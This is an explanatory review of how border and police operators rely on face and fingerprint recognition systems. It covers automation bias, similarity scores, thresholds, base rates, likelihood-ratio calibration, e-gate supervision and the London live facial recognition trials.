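# Similarity scores and traffic-light displays in biometric identification: do they reduce operator over-reliance?

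## What do operators do, and what counts as over-reliance?

Biometric identification uses bodily features, most often the face or fingerprints, to establish who somebody is. Computers compare the features, but at borders, in police work and in passport offices, a person called the operator usually makes or confirms the final decision. The operator sees the system's result, perhaps as a one-word verdict, a number or a colour, and has to decide how much to rely on it.

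Suppose a border officer is supervising e-gates at an airport. A traveller puts a passport on the reader and looks into the camera. The officer's screen shows the live image next to the passport photograph, with the word "same" in green. The officer is unsure, because the jaw looks different but the photograph is eight years old. The officer may admit an impostor by accepting the verdict, or delay a legitimate traveller by overruling it.

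According to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018), operators at automated border gates in the United Kingdom and the European Union confirm the system's correct decisions, overrule its wrong ones and handle cases it cannot resolve. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, projected that the gates would wrongly accept impostors on 0.1% of trials and wrongly reject genuine travellers on 5–10%. On those figures, an officer who correctly overruled the system would usually be admitting a genuine traveller it had rejected.

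### One pair or a whole list

The officer at the gate is doing a one-to-one comparison, or verification, which checks whether two samples show the same person. The system gives a verdict on the pair. The operator can endorse or overturn it but is responsible for the decision either way, as Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) point out in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*.

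A one-to-many search, or identification, compares one sample with every record in a database, without a claimed identity. It returns a candidate list, a ranked set of possible matches. White, Towler and colleagues (2021) describe the common uses in *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, written evidence to the British Parliament. Investigators search a database of known people using a face from a security camera or a phone. Passport offices run the same kind of search to catch applicants who already hold a document under another name. A live watchlist search compares faces passing a camera with a list of persons of interest. In all these uses, the operator decides which candidate, if any, is the right one. With poor images, the operator may have to go through more than a hundred candidates.

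Fingerprint examiners work in a similar way. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) explains that the examiner enters an unknown print, receives a ranked list of known ones and often finds "close non-matches" among them, which are very similar prints from other people. A list is harder to judge than a pair because the search has picked the most similar records out of perhaps a million. Everybody on the list therefore resembles the person sought, who may not be in the database.

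### How the result reaches the operator

The simplest display is a match label, which shows only "match" or "mismatch". The system bases this label on a similarity score, a number it computes for how alike the two samples are. It declares a match when the score reaches a set value, the match threshold. Some displays also show the score itself. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, showed volunteers scores from 0 to 1 with the threshold at 0.5, so that they could tell a match at 0.52 from a match at 0.97.

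A traffic-light display sorts results into a few colours, usually green, amber and red. Candidate lists rank possible matches, and some also show a score beside each face. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (2026) concerns an Italian system of this kind. Other displays mark the facial features used in the comparison.

Two arguments support showing operators more than a label. Mueller and colleagues argue that a pair whose score lies near the threshold is more likely to be an error than one whose score lies far from it, so an operator can look harder and trust the system less at 0.52, and move on at 0.97. They also cite models of joint decision-making in which a person and an aid do best when the aid provides its evidence, which a label leaves out, as well as its conclusion.

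This works only if looking harder helps on the pairs the system scores as borderline. There is some reason to doubt that it does. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Carragher and Hancock that people's accuracy on a pair of faces correlates with the algorithm's score for it, so humans and systems tend to err on the same pairs. A borderline score may therefore direct the operator to the faces that people find hardest. Whether looking harder helps at all depends on how good people are at comparing strangers' faces, and most are not good at it.

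### How well people match unfamiliar faces

People match the faces of friends and celebrities with little trouble, which is probably why they expect the task to be easy. With strangers, the average person errs on 10–30% of pairs, depending on the test, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024). Guessing would give an error rate of 50%. Laboratory tests may also overstate people's ability, because most use as many mismatches as matches. In an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, cited by Mueller and colleagues, participants missed about a quarter of mismatches when these made up half of the pairs, and nearly half when mismatches made up a tenth, which is still more than the share of impostors at a real border.

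Practice does not reliably make people better at matching faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had students go to the desks of 30 passport officers in Sydney with a card whose code brought up a photograph of either the student or a lookalike. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones, even though the task was made easier by using photographs that were only days old and lookalikes drawn from a small and varied group of students. Length of service made no difference. On a standard test of face matching, the officers averaged 79.2%, against a norm of 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could easily be due to chance. White, Kemp and colleagues suggest that officers do not learn from experience because they seldom find out whether they were right. In one contrary result, again cited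 by Mueller and colleagues, German passport officers beat novices, although the longest-serving officers did worst.

People make more errors when they search a candidate list for a match than when they compare a single pair of faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people candidate lists made from real passport photographs. Untrained participants got more than half of the lists wrong, and passport officers who checked an average of 60 such lists a day did no better than students.

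Some people are much better at this, including forensic facial examiners, who compare faces feature by feature for investigations and courts, and super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability. Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, tested both groups on 20 difficult pairs from a professional proficiency test. Each person's score was the chance that they rated a random same-person pair above a random different-person pair, so guessing again scores 50%. Novices reached 76.2%, super-recognisers 88.0% and examiners 91.0%, while laboratories that submitted a joint answer reached 97.4%.

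However, the examiners took an average of 8.7 hours over those 20 pairs, while the super-recognisers took 1.1. In a separate test with two seconds per pair, examiners did no better than students, so their skill would be of limited use at a busy gate. Super-recognisers are fast, but they tended to answer "same person" and were very confident in some of their mistakes. They are also hard to identify. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) tested 270 Berlin police officers on authentic police material. The 68 officers classed as super-recognisers by laboratory tests did better as a group, but those tests were poor at predicting how well an individual officer would do.

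Carragher and colleagues note that many of the best algorithms exceed 99.9% accuracy on high-quality images. With such images, the usual arrangement has a less accurate person reviewing the output of a more accurate algorithm.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces errors of commission, in which the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, for instance by detaining the wrong person, and errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the system raised no alarm. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses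 the same division.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting contrary evidence that is readily available. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. An officer who never looks at the two faces shows weak automation bias, while one who sees that the jaw is wrong and still defers to the green label shows strong automation bias. The distinction matters for display design because a borderline score might get the first officer to look, but the second has already looked and needs a reason to trust what he or she saw.

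The European Union's AI Act also uses the term. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or reverse the output. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though policing and border control may be exempt.

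Automation bias is a tendency, while over-reliance is an outcome in which the operator accepts the system's output when it is wrong. Under-reliance is overruling the system when it is right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts that Parasuraman and Riley called the two misuse and disuse in 1997 and treated them as opposite failures. A single pair of faces has four possible outcomes, because the system can be right or wrong and the operator can accept or overrule it.

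| | Operator agrees | Operator overrules |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Correct decision | Under-reliance: the operator creates an error |
| **System wrong** | Over-reliance: the error stands | Correct decision: the operator removes an error |

Operators who agree with the system less often may become more or less accurate, depending on which answers they overrule, so a fall in agreement is not in itself a sign of healthy scepticism. Suppose a system is right on 95 of 100 pairs. An operator who always agrees also gets 95 right. One who overrules the system five times may get anywhere from 90 to 100 right. One who overrules it 15 times gets at most 90 right, even after catching all five of its errors, because the other ten interventions replace correct answers with wrong ones. The range of possible results is wider with a weaker system. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes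 as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates that if a system is 66.7% accurate and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their joint accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore reject the rate of agreement as a measure of appropriate reliance. Their review of 22 studies also reveals a weakness in the table. When an operator accepts a false match, the table counts this as over-reliance even if the operator would have made the same mistake without the system. Experimenters can tell whether the system changed the operator's decision only if they record a decision before showing the system's result.

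Fok and Weld raise a different objection in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). Nobody can know at the moment of decision whether the system is right. If a person is 60% accurate at a task and the system 99.999%, an unsure person does well to defer, and it seems perverse to call this inappropriate on the rare occasion when the system is wrong. They would judge reliance by whether the operator follows whichever of the two is more likely to be correct. That is surely the fairer standard for an operator. When judging a display, though, it still matters whether the system was right, because the score is meant to warn the operator when the system is likely to be wrong.

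### Sensitivity and criterion

Counting correct decisions treats all errors alike, but at a border, admitting an impostor can do far more harm than delaying a genuine traveller. Researchers therefore often use two measures from signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions under uncertainty. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well somebody tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The criterion (c) measures how far they lean towards one answer.

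Both start from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of same-person pairs to which the operator answers "same person". The false-alarm rate F is the share of different-person pairs that get that same, now wrong, answer. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(0.5) is 0. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

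The Sydney passport officers accepted 94% of valid photographs and 14% of fraudulent ones, so H = 0.94 and F = 0.14. The normal curve gives z(0.94) = 1.555 and z(0.14) = −1.080. Hence d′ = 1.555 + 1.080 ≈ 2.64, where guessing would give 0, and c = −½ × 0.475 ≈ −0.24. The negative sign indicates a leaning towards "same person". (Researchers normally compute both measures for each participant and then average, so figures from group totals are approximate.)

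In a later test by White, Kemp and colleagues, officers and students compared new photographs with older ones. Together they got 70.9% of same-person pairs and 89.4% of different-person pairs right, so H = 0.709 and F = 0.106. Sensitivity was lower than in the earlier test, with d′ about 1.80, and the leaning had reversed towards "different people", with c about +0.35. White, Kemp and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because a photograph looks less like its owner as it ages, but no more like anybody else.

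A new display can change either measure. If d′ rises, operators are telling people apart better. If only c rises, they catch more impostors but also turn away more genuine travellers, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

The sign of c depends on which correct answer a paper counts as a hit, so values from different papers may not be directly comparable. Mueller and colleagues count a correct "same person" as a hit, as the formulas above do, but they warn that others, including Papesh and colleagues, count a correct "different people" instead. Under that convention, the same decisions by the 30 Sydney officers give a hit rate of 0.86 and a false-alarm rate of 0.06. Their d′ is still 2.64, but their c changes from −0.24 to +0.24.

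## What does a similarity score tell an operator?

A similarity score is the result of a short series of computations. Even when it looks like a percentage, it does not directly measure how likely it is that two samples come from the same person, which is what the operator has to judge.

### From image to score

A face recognition algorithm has three parts, as the US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains. A detector finds the face in the image, then straightens, crops and resizes it. A feature extractor, nowadays a neural network, converts the result into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator computes the similarity score from two templates.

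Developers train the network on labelled photographs of many people. It learns to produce similar templates from different photographs of one person, whatever the lighting, pose, expression or age, and dissimilar templates from photographs of different people. The comparator is usually much simpler. It treats each template as an arrow (a vector) in a space of many dimensions, and measures either the distance between two arrows or the angle between them. A common choice is the cosine of the angle. For templates a and b,

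similarity = cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers and |a| is the length of a. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. If templates had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would each have length 5, and their similarity would be (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96.

Real templates are much longer, and strangers' templates usually lie at wide angles to each other. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, used cosine similarity to remove near-duplicates from a collection of synthetic faces, with a limit of 0.5. On that scale, 0.5 indicates a strong resemblance, although it looks like a 50% chance of a match.

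The score also leaves out some details an operator can see. The National Academies note that algorithms typically shrink the face to between 112 and 256 pixels across, which removes skin pores and similar detail. Human examiners value high-resolution images because a mole or scar that appears in only one of the two photographs can rule out a match, sometimes even between identical twins. An operator with good images may therefore have sound reasons to disagree with a high score.

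### Why 0.8 does not mean 80%

Each developer chooses its own scale for similarity scores. The National Academies list scales that run from 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000, 2 to 3 and 0.6 to 0.9, and point out that no standard governs any of them. Patrick Grother, who tests face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the scores that four algorithms gave the same two photographs of John Lennon (Grother, 2026, *Face Recognition*, talk slides).

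| Algorithm | Score | Share of different-person pairs scoring as high | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | under 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | under 1 in 2 million | Strong match |
| Cogent (Thales), 2014 | 2521 | 48% | Failed match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 0.2% | Failed match |

An operator who knew only the scores would probably make the mistake of trusting NEC's 0.562 more than Paravision's 0.4118. The third column is much more useful because it gives the false match rate with the threshold set at each score.

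Even the trade press can misread these scores. Between two submissions, the fingerprint developer Innovatrics's threshold fell from 2,422,541 to 0.916 at the same false positive rate, most likely because the company had changed its scale. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* reported a "major gain" by Innovatrics and took the old threshold to mean that only impractically high scores could count as matches.

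A percentage sign makes a score even easier to misread, because "98%" looks like a probability when it may only be 98 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some developers also scale their scores so that nearly all same-person pairs score close to 100 and nearly all different-person pairs score close to 0. On such a scale, a false match may well score in the nineties too. The National Academies state that a similarity score cannot be interpreted as a probability or a "percentage match", and warn that operators who interpret it that way may bias their own review of the images.

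Image quality also affects the score. A badly focused photograph can give a low score even when both images show the same person, so a low score may mean either different people or a poor picture. A poor image can also give a high score when the people are different. Grother shows this happening with a face of only 32 by 24 pixels, and reports that turning the head away from the camera raises the rates of both false and missed matches. The operator should therefore check the quality of the images before giving much weight to the score.

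### How an agency sets the threshold

The system's owner, such as a border agency, sets the match threshold, often on the supplier's advice. The owner first chooses the false match rate it will tolerate. Testers then run the system on many pairs known to show different people, sort the scores, and find the score that only the tolerated share of pairs reaches. With ten million pairs and a target of 1 in 100,000, the threshold is the hundredth-highest score. NIST repeats this procedure for every algorithm it tests. For the comparisons in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, it sets each algorithm's threshold at the score that gives a false match rate of 0.00003 or 0.00001.

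A higher threshold admits fewer false matches but misses more true ones. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, measured both effects in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 police photographs and 3,914 searches for people who were not.

| Threshold | Person present and found | Person absent, but somebody returned |
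|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 100% | 10% |
| 2010 | 100% | 5% |
| 2343 | 100% | 1% |
| 3052 to 3981 | 100% | 0% |
| 6040 | 99% | 0% |
| 7727 | 95% | 0% |
| 8640 | 90% | 0% |

Same-person pairs scored between 3981 and 18,922, and the best-scoring wrong candidates between 1077 and 3051, so any threshold between 3051 and 3981 separated the two groups without error. (A threshold of 0.6, which POST, the UK Parliament's science office, says some British police systems use, would have returned somebody in every search.) The photographs were mostly good, however, and the National Physical Laboratory cautions that agencies may have to adjust the threshold to the quality of their images.

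The same threshold can also produce very different false match rates for different groups of people. In Grother's results for one algorithm, the threshold corresponds to a nominal false match rate of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 when both men came from Eastern Europe and about 1 in 1,550 when both came from West Africa. An operator who sees the same score for two such pairs should be less confident about the West African pair, but can't tell this from the score.

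Better cameras would not remove these errors. NIST attributes most false matches to real resemblance between faces, which occurs even in pristine images. Identical twins are the extreme case. The National Physical Laboratory had one pair among its 401 volunteers, and comparing the twins with each other gave scores typical of two photographs of one person. The laboratory excluded those comparisons from its results for people absent from the database.

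### The same threshold at a gate and in a search

Suppose an agency sets its threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The share of matches that are true depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of compared pairs that show the same person.

The first example is a passport gate used by a million travellers, 1,000 of whom are impostors who do not resemble the person in the passport. The system accepts 99% of the 999,000 genuine travellers, which gives 989,010 true matches. It accepts one impostor in 100,000, so the expected number of false matches is 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01. The agency can therefore expect one false match per hundred million travellers, so an operator who sees "match" can be practically certain that it is true.

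Now suppose the police use the same system, with the same threshold, to run 1,000 searches of a database of a million photographs. The person sought is in the database in half of the searches, and the system finds 99% of those people, which gives 495 true matches. Each search also compares the face with photographs of about a million other people, and 1 in 100,000 of them reaches the threshold. That makes about ten false matches in each search and about 10,000 in all, so about 4.7% of the matches (495 of 10,495) are true.

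| | Gate | Database search |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Same-person pairs | 999,000 | 500 |
| True matches | 989,010 | 495 |
| False matches | 0.01 | about 10,000 |
| Share of matches that are true | over 99.999% | 4.7% |

The second calculation assumes that a search consists of a million independent one-to-one comparisons, each with the same chance of a false match. The average of ten false matches depends only on the rate, but independence affects how they are spread over the searches. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search returns no false match is 0.99999 to the power of one million, or about 1 in 22,000. Real systems may not fit the assumption. As NIST notes, some search algorithms do not make separate comparisons, and only tests of actual searches can establish their error rates.

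The first calculation understates the risk if impostors choose their passports well. Somebody who borrows a document from a sibling or a lookalike has a better than 1 in 100,000 chance of being accepted. If the system accepted a tenth of the impostors, 100 of them would get through per million travellers. Impostors are so rare that 99.99% of all matches would still be true, but the operator would need to catch those 100 people.

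Few agencies would run a large search at a gate's threshold, and a stricter threshold gives much better results. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million, the same 1,000 searches would return about 100 false matches. If the system still found 99% of the people who were in the database, 83% of all matches would be true. Good algorithms can achieve this on good images. In the National Physical Laboratory searches, the system compared people absent from the database with those in it about 700 million times, and no comparison scored 3052 or higher.

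Criminal investigators, however, often use no threshold. According to the National Academies, the system then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, so every search for someone who is not in the database returns only wrong candidates.

### Calibration and likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists have a number that says more than a raw score. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the observed score is under two explanations:

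likelihood ratio = P(score, if same person) / P(score, if different people)

A ratio of 1,000, as Geradts puts it, should mean that the score is 1,000 times more probable if the images show one person than if they show two. It does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that they show one person. To get those odds, one has to multiply by the odds that held before anybody saw the score, which is a form of Bayes' theorem:

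odds after the score = likelihood ratio × odds before the score

In the earlier example, the system reports a match with probability 0.99 if the two images show the same person and 0.00001 if they do not. A match label alone therefore has a likelihood ratio of 99,000 in both settings, but multiplying the prior odds by that ratio gives very different results. At the gate, the prior odds were 999 to 1 in favour of a genuine traveller, and the label raises them to about 99 million to 1. In the database search, only 500 of a billion comparisons involved the same person, so the prior odds were about 1 to 2 million. The label raises them to about 1 to 20, which is the 4.7% found above.

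A likelihood ratio for the exact score improves on the label because it separates weak matches from strong ones. A pair that barely reaches the threshold will usually have a ratio well below 99,000, while a pair far above the threshold will usually have a higher one. The ratio also means the same thing whatever score scale the developer uses. Practitioners can express the ratio in words, using "weak", "medium" and "strong" for ranges of values, as *3D Face Reconstruction* (2023) describes.

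Calibration converts scores into likelihood ratios. An analyst collects pairs of images whose identities are known, has the system score them, and works out how much more common each score is among same-person pairs than among different-person pairs. Geradts did this with logistic regression, which in its basic form assumes that the logarithm of the ratio rises linearly with the score. Geradts also capped the ratio at both ends, where there were too few data to support more extreme values.

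The accuracy of the result depends on the reference pairs. Geradts tested eight recognition systems, including a commercial one in forensic use, on 4,991 synthetic people from 18 ancestry groups. Error rates hardly differed between groups on passport photographs, but they did differ on imitation security-camera images and video, and a single calibration for everybody gave ratios that were too high for some groups and too low for others. Relative to the average group, it overstated the evidence about twofold for Indonesian faces and understated it by a factor of about 2.6 for Northern European ones, a more than fivefold gap between the two extremes.

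Geradts repeated the test on two collections of real faces because the software that generates synthetic faces may make some groups look more uniform than they are. Ratios were again too high for Indian faces and too low for White faces. The ratios for the extreme groups differed by a factor of about six to fifteen in one collection, depending on the system, but only about two in the other, which had better images. The direction of the error therefore seems reliable, though its size depends on the collection.

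Geradts rejects separate calibration for each group as a remedy because someone would first have to establish the suspect's ancestry, and because it did not improve overall accuracy in the tests.

The ratio can also mislead when two people look alike. Pairs of synthetic lookalikes got a ratio above 1, which counts as evidence for the same person, in 74–84% of cases, and a ratio above 100 in 7–9%. The cause is the choice of comparison more than the arithmetic. The ratio compares "same person" with "different people of the kind in the reference data", who are mostly not lookalikes. An officer who suspects that a traveller has borrowed a sister's passport needs a ratio calibrated on sisters, and few agencies are likely to have the data for that.

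### The false matches that people miss

Even if an agency calibrates its scores well, an operator still has to compare the faces. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested whether people can spot the false matches that current commercial algorithms make.

The researchers ran passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people through four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The four thresholds marked off three ranges of scores. After removing twins, the researchers selected the three highest-scoring pairs of different people from each range. Each pair would be a false match for an agency that set its threshold at the bottom of that pair's range.

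The reviewers were 801 volunteers without training in face comparison. Each judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine false matches and three genuine ones, with no time limit. They answered on a seven-point scale from absolutely certain the people were different to absolutely certain they were the same. The middle column below counts every answer on the "same person" side of the scale as an acceptance.

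| Range, by false match rate | False matches accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest: 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Middle: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 | 0.41 |
| Strictest: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 | 0.18 |

Reviewers were thus more than twice as likely to accept a false match from the strictest range as one from the loosest, and most of the decline came in the last step. The false matches with the highest scores are also the hardest for people to spot, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to catch a very good algorithm's mistakes.

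Reviewers still rejected almost four in five false matches in the strictest range. That figure slightly overstates their accuracy, because Edakoth and colleagues counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. The reviewers also accepted only 67% of the genuine pairs, so they would have turned away a third of the people the algorithms had correctly matched. The researchers suggest that the unusual mix, with three false matches for every genuine pair, may have encouraged reviewers to answer "different".

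Edakoth and colleagues interpret the fall in c as a sign that reviewers applied a less cautious standard to the strictest range. That seems doubtful, and the simpler explanation is that the faces in that range look more alike. The pairs came in random order and nobody knew which range they belonged to, so the faces themselves were the reviewers' only cue for changing their standard. Both measures used the same genuine pairs for all three ranges, so c had to fall once reviewers accepted more false matches.

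A strict threshold can still make sense because it leaves far fewer errors, even though each one is harder to catch. Out of every million comparisons between different people, about 900 fall in the loosest range and nine in the strictest. At the acceptance rates in the table, reviewers would let through about 76 false matches from the loosest range and two from the strictest.

d′ also differed between the four algorithms. In the strictest range it ran from 1.06 to 1.44, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. Edakoth and colleagues conclude that before buying an algorithm, agencies should consider how well people can catch its errors. The idea is sensible, but the evidence for ranking these four is thin, because each contributed only three pairs to each range. Some pairs appeared for two algorithms, so the strictest range contains only nine different pairs of faces. With 801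 reviewers, the averages for those nine pairs are precise, but another nine might give different averages. The photographs were also better than most that operators see, and trained examiners would probably do better than these volunteers.

The reviewers saw neither scores nor verdicts, so that the algorithm wouldn't influence them. The experiment therefore measures how difficult the task is, not how a display affects decisions, but it does suggest where a displayed score could help. If an agency sets its threshold at 1 in 1,000, the false matches that score close to the threshold are mostly ones that people already catch nine times in ten, while the ones people miss most often have high, reassuring scores. At a threshold of 1 in 100,000, the easy false matches disappear, and a score just above the threshold marks pairs that are hard to judge.

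## What do operators of working systems see, and how have they acted on it?

A displayed score can help only if the person making the decision sees it early enough to use it. In working systems, this does not always happen. An officer behind a row of passport gates, an officer looking for wanted people in a crowd and a detective who has asked for a database search get different information and have very different amounts of time to use it.

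### Behind the passport gates

Frontex's 2015 technical guidelines for automated gates require the supervising officer's screen to show the overall result of the face check. The screen should also show the two images compared, one from the passport chip and one from the gate's camera, and Frontex recommends letting the officer call up further details. A gate that displays only a match label and the two faces therefore meets the requirement.

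The officer may see only the verdict, but the system still computes a score for every traveller, and Frontex recommends that the people who set the threshold use these scores to check it. The software compares each live face with the passport photographs of the last ten travellers and calculates how often two different people would have passed as a match. Frontex wants at least 30,000 of these comparisons, which takes about 3,000 travellers. At the highest false match rate it permits, 1 in 1,000, 30,000 comparisons should produce about 30 false matches.

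At that false match rate, most of the system's errors would be the kind that the untrained reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' study usually caught. But those reviewers saw one pair at a time and had no time limit.

Gate officers work under very different conditions, because each supervises several gates while also watching the queue for suspicious behaviour and dealing with anything the gates cannot handle. Frontex's *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) describes field tests in which one officer could typically supervise between three and ten gates. It advises a maximum of seven gates for arrivals and ten for departures, and no more than 30 minutes at a stretch when the flow of travellers is continuous. National practice ranged from three gates per officer in France and the Netherlands to as many as ten in Finland.

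According to the same guidelines, an agency might get one officer to supervise more gates by reducing or simplifying what the screen shows and moving less important data into pop-ups. That advice conflicts with the case for displaying scores, since a number for each of ten gates is a lot to read. A designer could compromise by showing the score only when it is close to the threshold, but the officer would then get no signal about the highest-scoring false matches, which are the hardest for people to spot.

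Britain has reduced the officer's role more than most countries have. According to *An inspection of ePassport gates June 2020 to January 2021*, the Border Force raised the number of gates per monitoring officer from five to ten in 2017, after an evaluation that sought to automate much of the officer's decision-making. The idea was that officers would be "doing less with each gate". At larger ports they watch live video of up to ten gates, and their principal tasks are to make sure that passengers enter one at a time, respond to watchlist matches and report faults.

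Comparing faces is not one of the monitoring officer's tasks. If the system wrongly accepts an impostor, the gate opens and the officer has no particular reason to look at the two photographs. Calling this automation bias would be misleading, because the officer has not weighed the system's result against anything. Displaying a score would make little difference unless the agency also made somebody responsible for acting on it.

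Long shifts make careful checking even less likely. British guidance recommends 30 minutes of continuous monitoring and sets a limit of one hour, but one officer told inspectors they had worked for up to three hours, and another found it hard to concentrate after two. Officers typically received about an hour of on-the-job training for the role. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for the border, accepted a recommendation to enforce the one-hour limit. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024) reports that when inspectors returned in May 2023, they watched officers at Stansted do the job for an hour and 45 minutes, and an officer at Luton had been doing it for almost two hours.

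A second officer, at the referrals desk, does compare faces. This officer sees passengers the gates have rejected and is instructed to assume that any of them may be an impostor. At the time of the first inspection, the guidance warned that the officer might not know why the gate had rejected someone, although up to 75% of rejections were for failed face recognition. By 2023 a new computer system gave a reason code. The code can distinguish a failed face check from an unreadable passport, but it presumably doesn't show how close the face came to matching. A similarity score would be useful here, because a genuine traveller with an old photograph probably falls just short of the threshold more often than an impostor does.

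The referrals officer can also run a second face comparison with a camera at the desk. Officers praised this equipment during the first inspection and said they used it regularly, but Neal's inspectors saw nobody use it at the three airports they visited. Neal suggests this may be because many referrals had nothing to do with faces. At Luton and Stansted, the gates were rejecting large numbers of European travellers because of out-of-date immigration records. An officer who spends the day clearing up such errors can reasonably expect the next rejection to be another one, and so may miss the rare impostor.

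### A face in the crowd

In live facial recognition, the system alerts an operator, often in a van nearby, when a passer-by's face scores high enough against a watchlist photograph. The operator sees the live image and the watchlist photograph and decides whether the match is credible. If it is, the operator radios a description to officers on the street, who stop the person and check their identity.

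Some alerts also carry a colour. Fussey, Davies and Innes explain in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* that in South Wales, pink stood for people with a warrant against them, amber for suspects and red for people who might be dangerous. The colours did not show similarity, so an amber alert could be a near-certain match and a red one a poor match. Observers noted that operators became worried when they could not find somebody marked red. That is understandable, but it shows how a display can make an officer keener to act without making the match more likely to be right.

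The number of alerts varied widely between deployments. The South Wales force used the technology at the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, where it produced 2,632 alerts over four days, or more than 650 a day. Many of the watchlist photographs were of poor quality. Operators judged 78 of the alerts (3%) credible. At the force's other deployments up to March 2018, they judged 80 of 268 alerts (about 30%) credible. Fussey and colleagues could not establish how many of these decisions were right, because they had systematic results of identity checks only for London.

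### What officers did in the London trials

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, held ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six, which researchers watched from the control rooms. Alerts were rare. In more than 50 hours of observation, researchers recorded 42 that could be analysed, and one ten-hour deployment produced a single alert.

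Officers accepted 26 of the 42 alerts (62%) and rejected 16. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the system had matched eight of the 22 correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Nobody checked the identities of the people in the 16 alerts that officers rejected, so some may have been correct matches. Even if all 16 were false, officers still acted on 14 of the 30 false alerts, or nearly half. The untrained volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues did much better, though they had far better photographs and no time pressure.

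Officers became more sceptical as the trials went on. They accepted each of the first seven alerts, only one of which was correct. An officer first rejected an alert almost halfway through the third observed deployment, after noticing that the woman on the watchlist was much older than the one on camera. From then on, officers accepted 19 of 35 alerts, and seven of the 15 people they stopped were correctly matched. Experience may well have helped, but Fussey and Murray point out that the watchlists, locations and equipment also changed.

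The briefings may have contributed to the early trust. Officers heard at every briefing that an alert was never enough to establish identity, but at one in June 2018 they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Even if true, this would only mean that the system never missed a wanted person who walked past. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how many innocent people the system would pick out, which the claim did not cover.

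Feedback could also mislead operators. In the first alert at Soho, in central London, the system matched someone to the wrong watchlist entry, but the fingerprint check showed that the person was wanted for something else. The police made an arrest, so the false match probably looked much like a success to the officers involved.

### The presumption to intervene

An operator who hesitates may lose sight of the person in the alert. To save time, some operators radioed a description to officers on the street while still examining the images. The officers tried to stop the person every time, even when the operators eventually decided that the match was not credible. Fussey and Murray call this a "presumption to intervene". At the second trial in Romford, in east London, the officers in the van adopted a policy of intervening whenever they disagreed about an alert.

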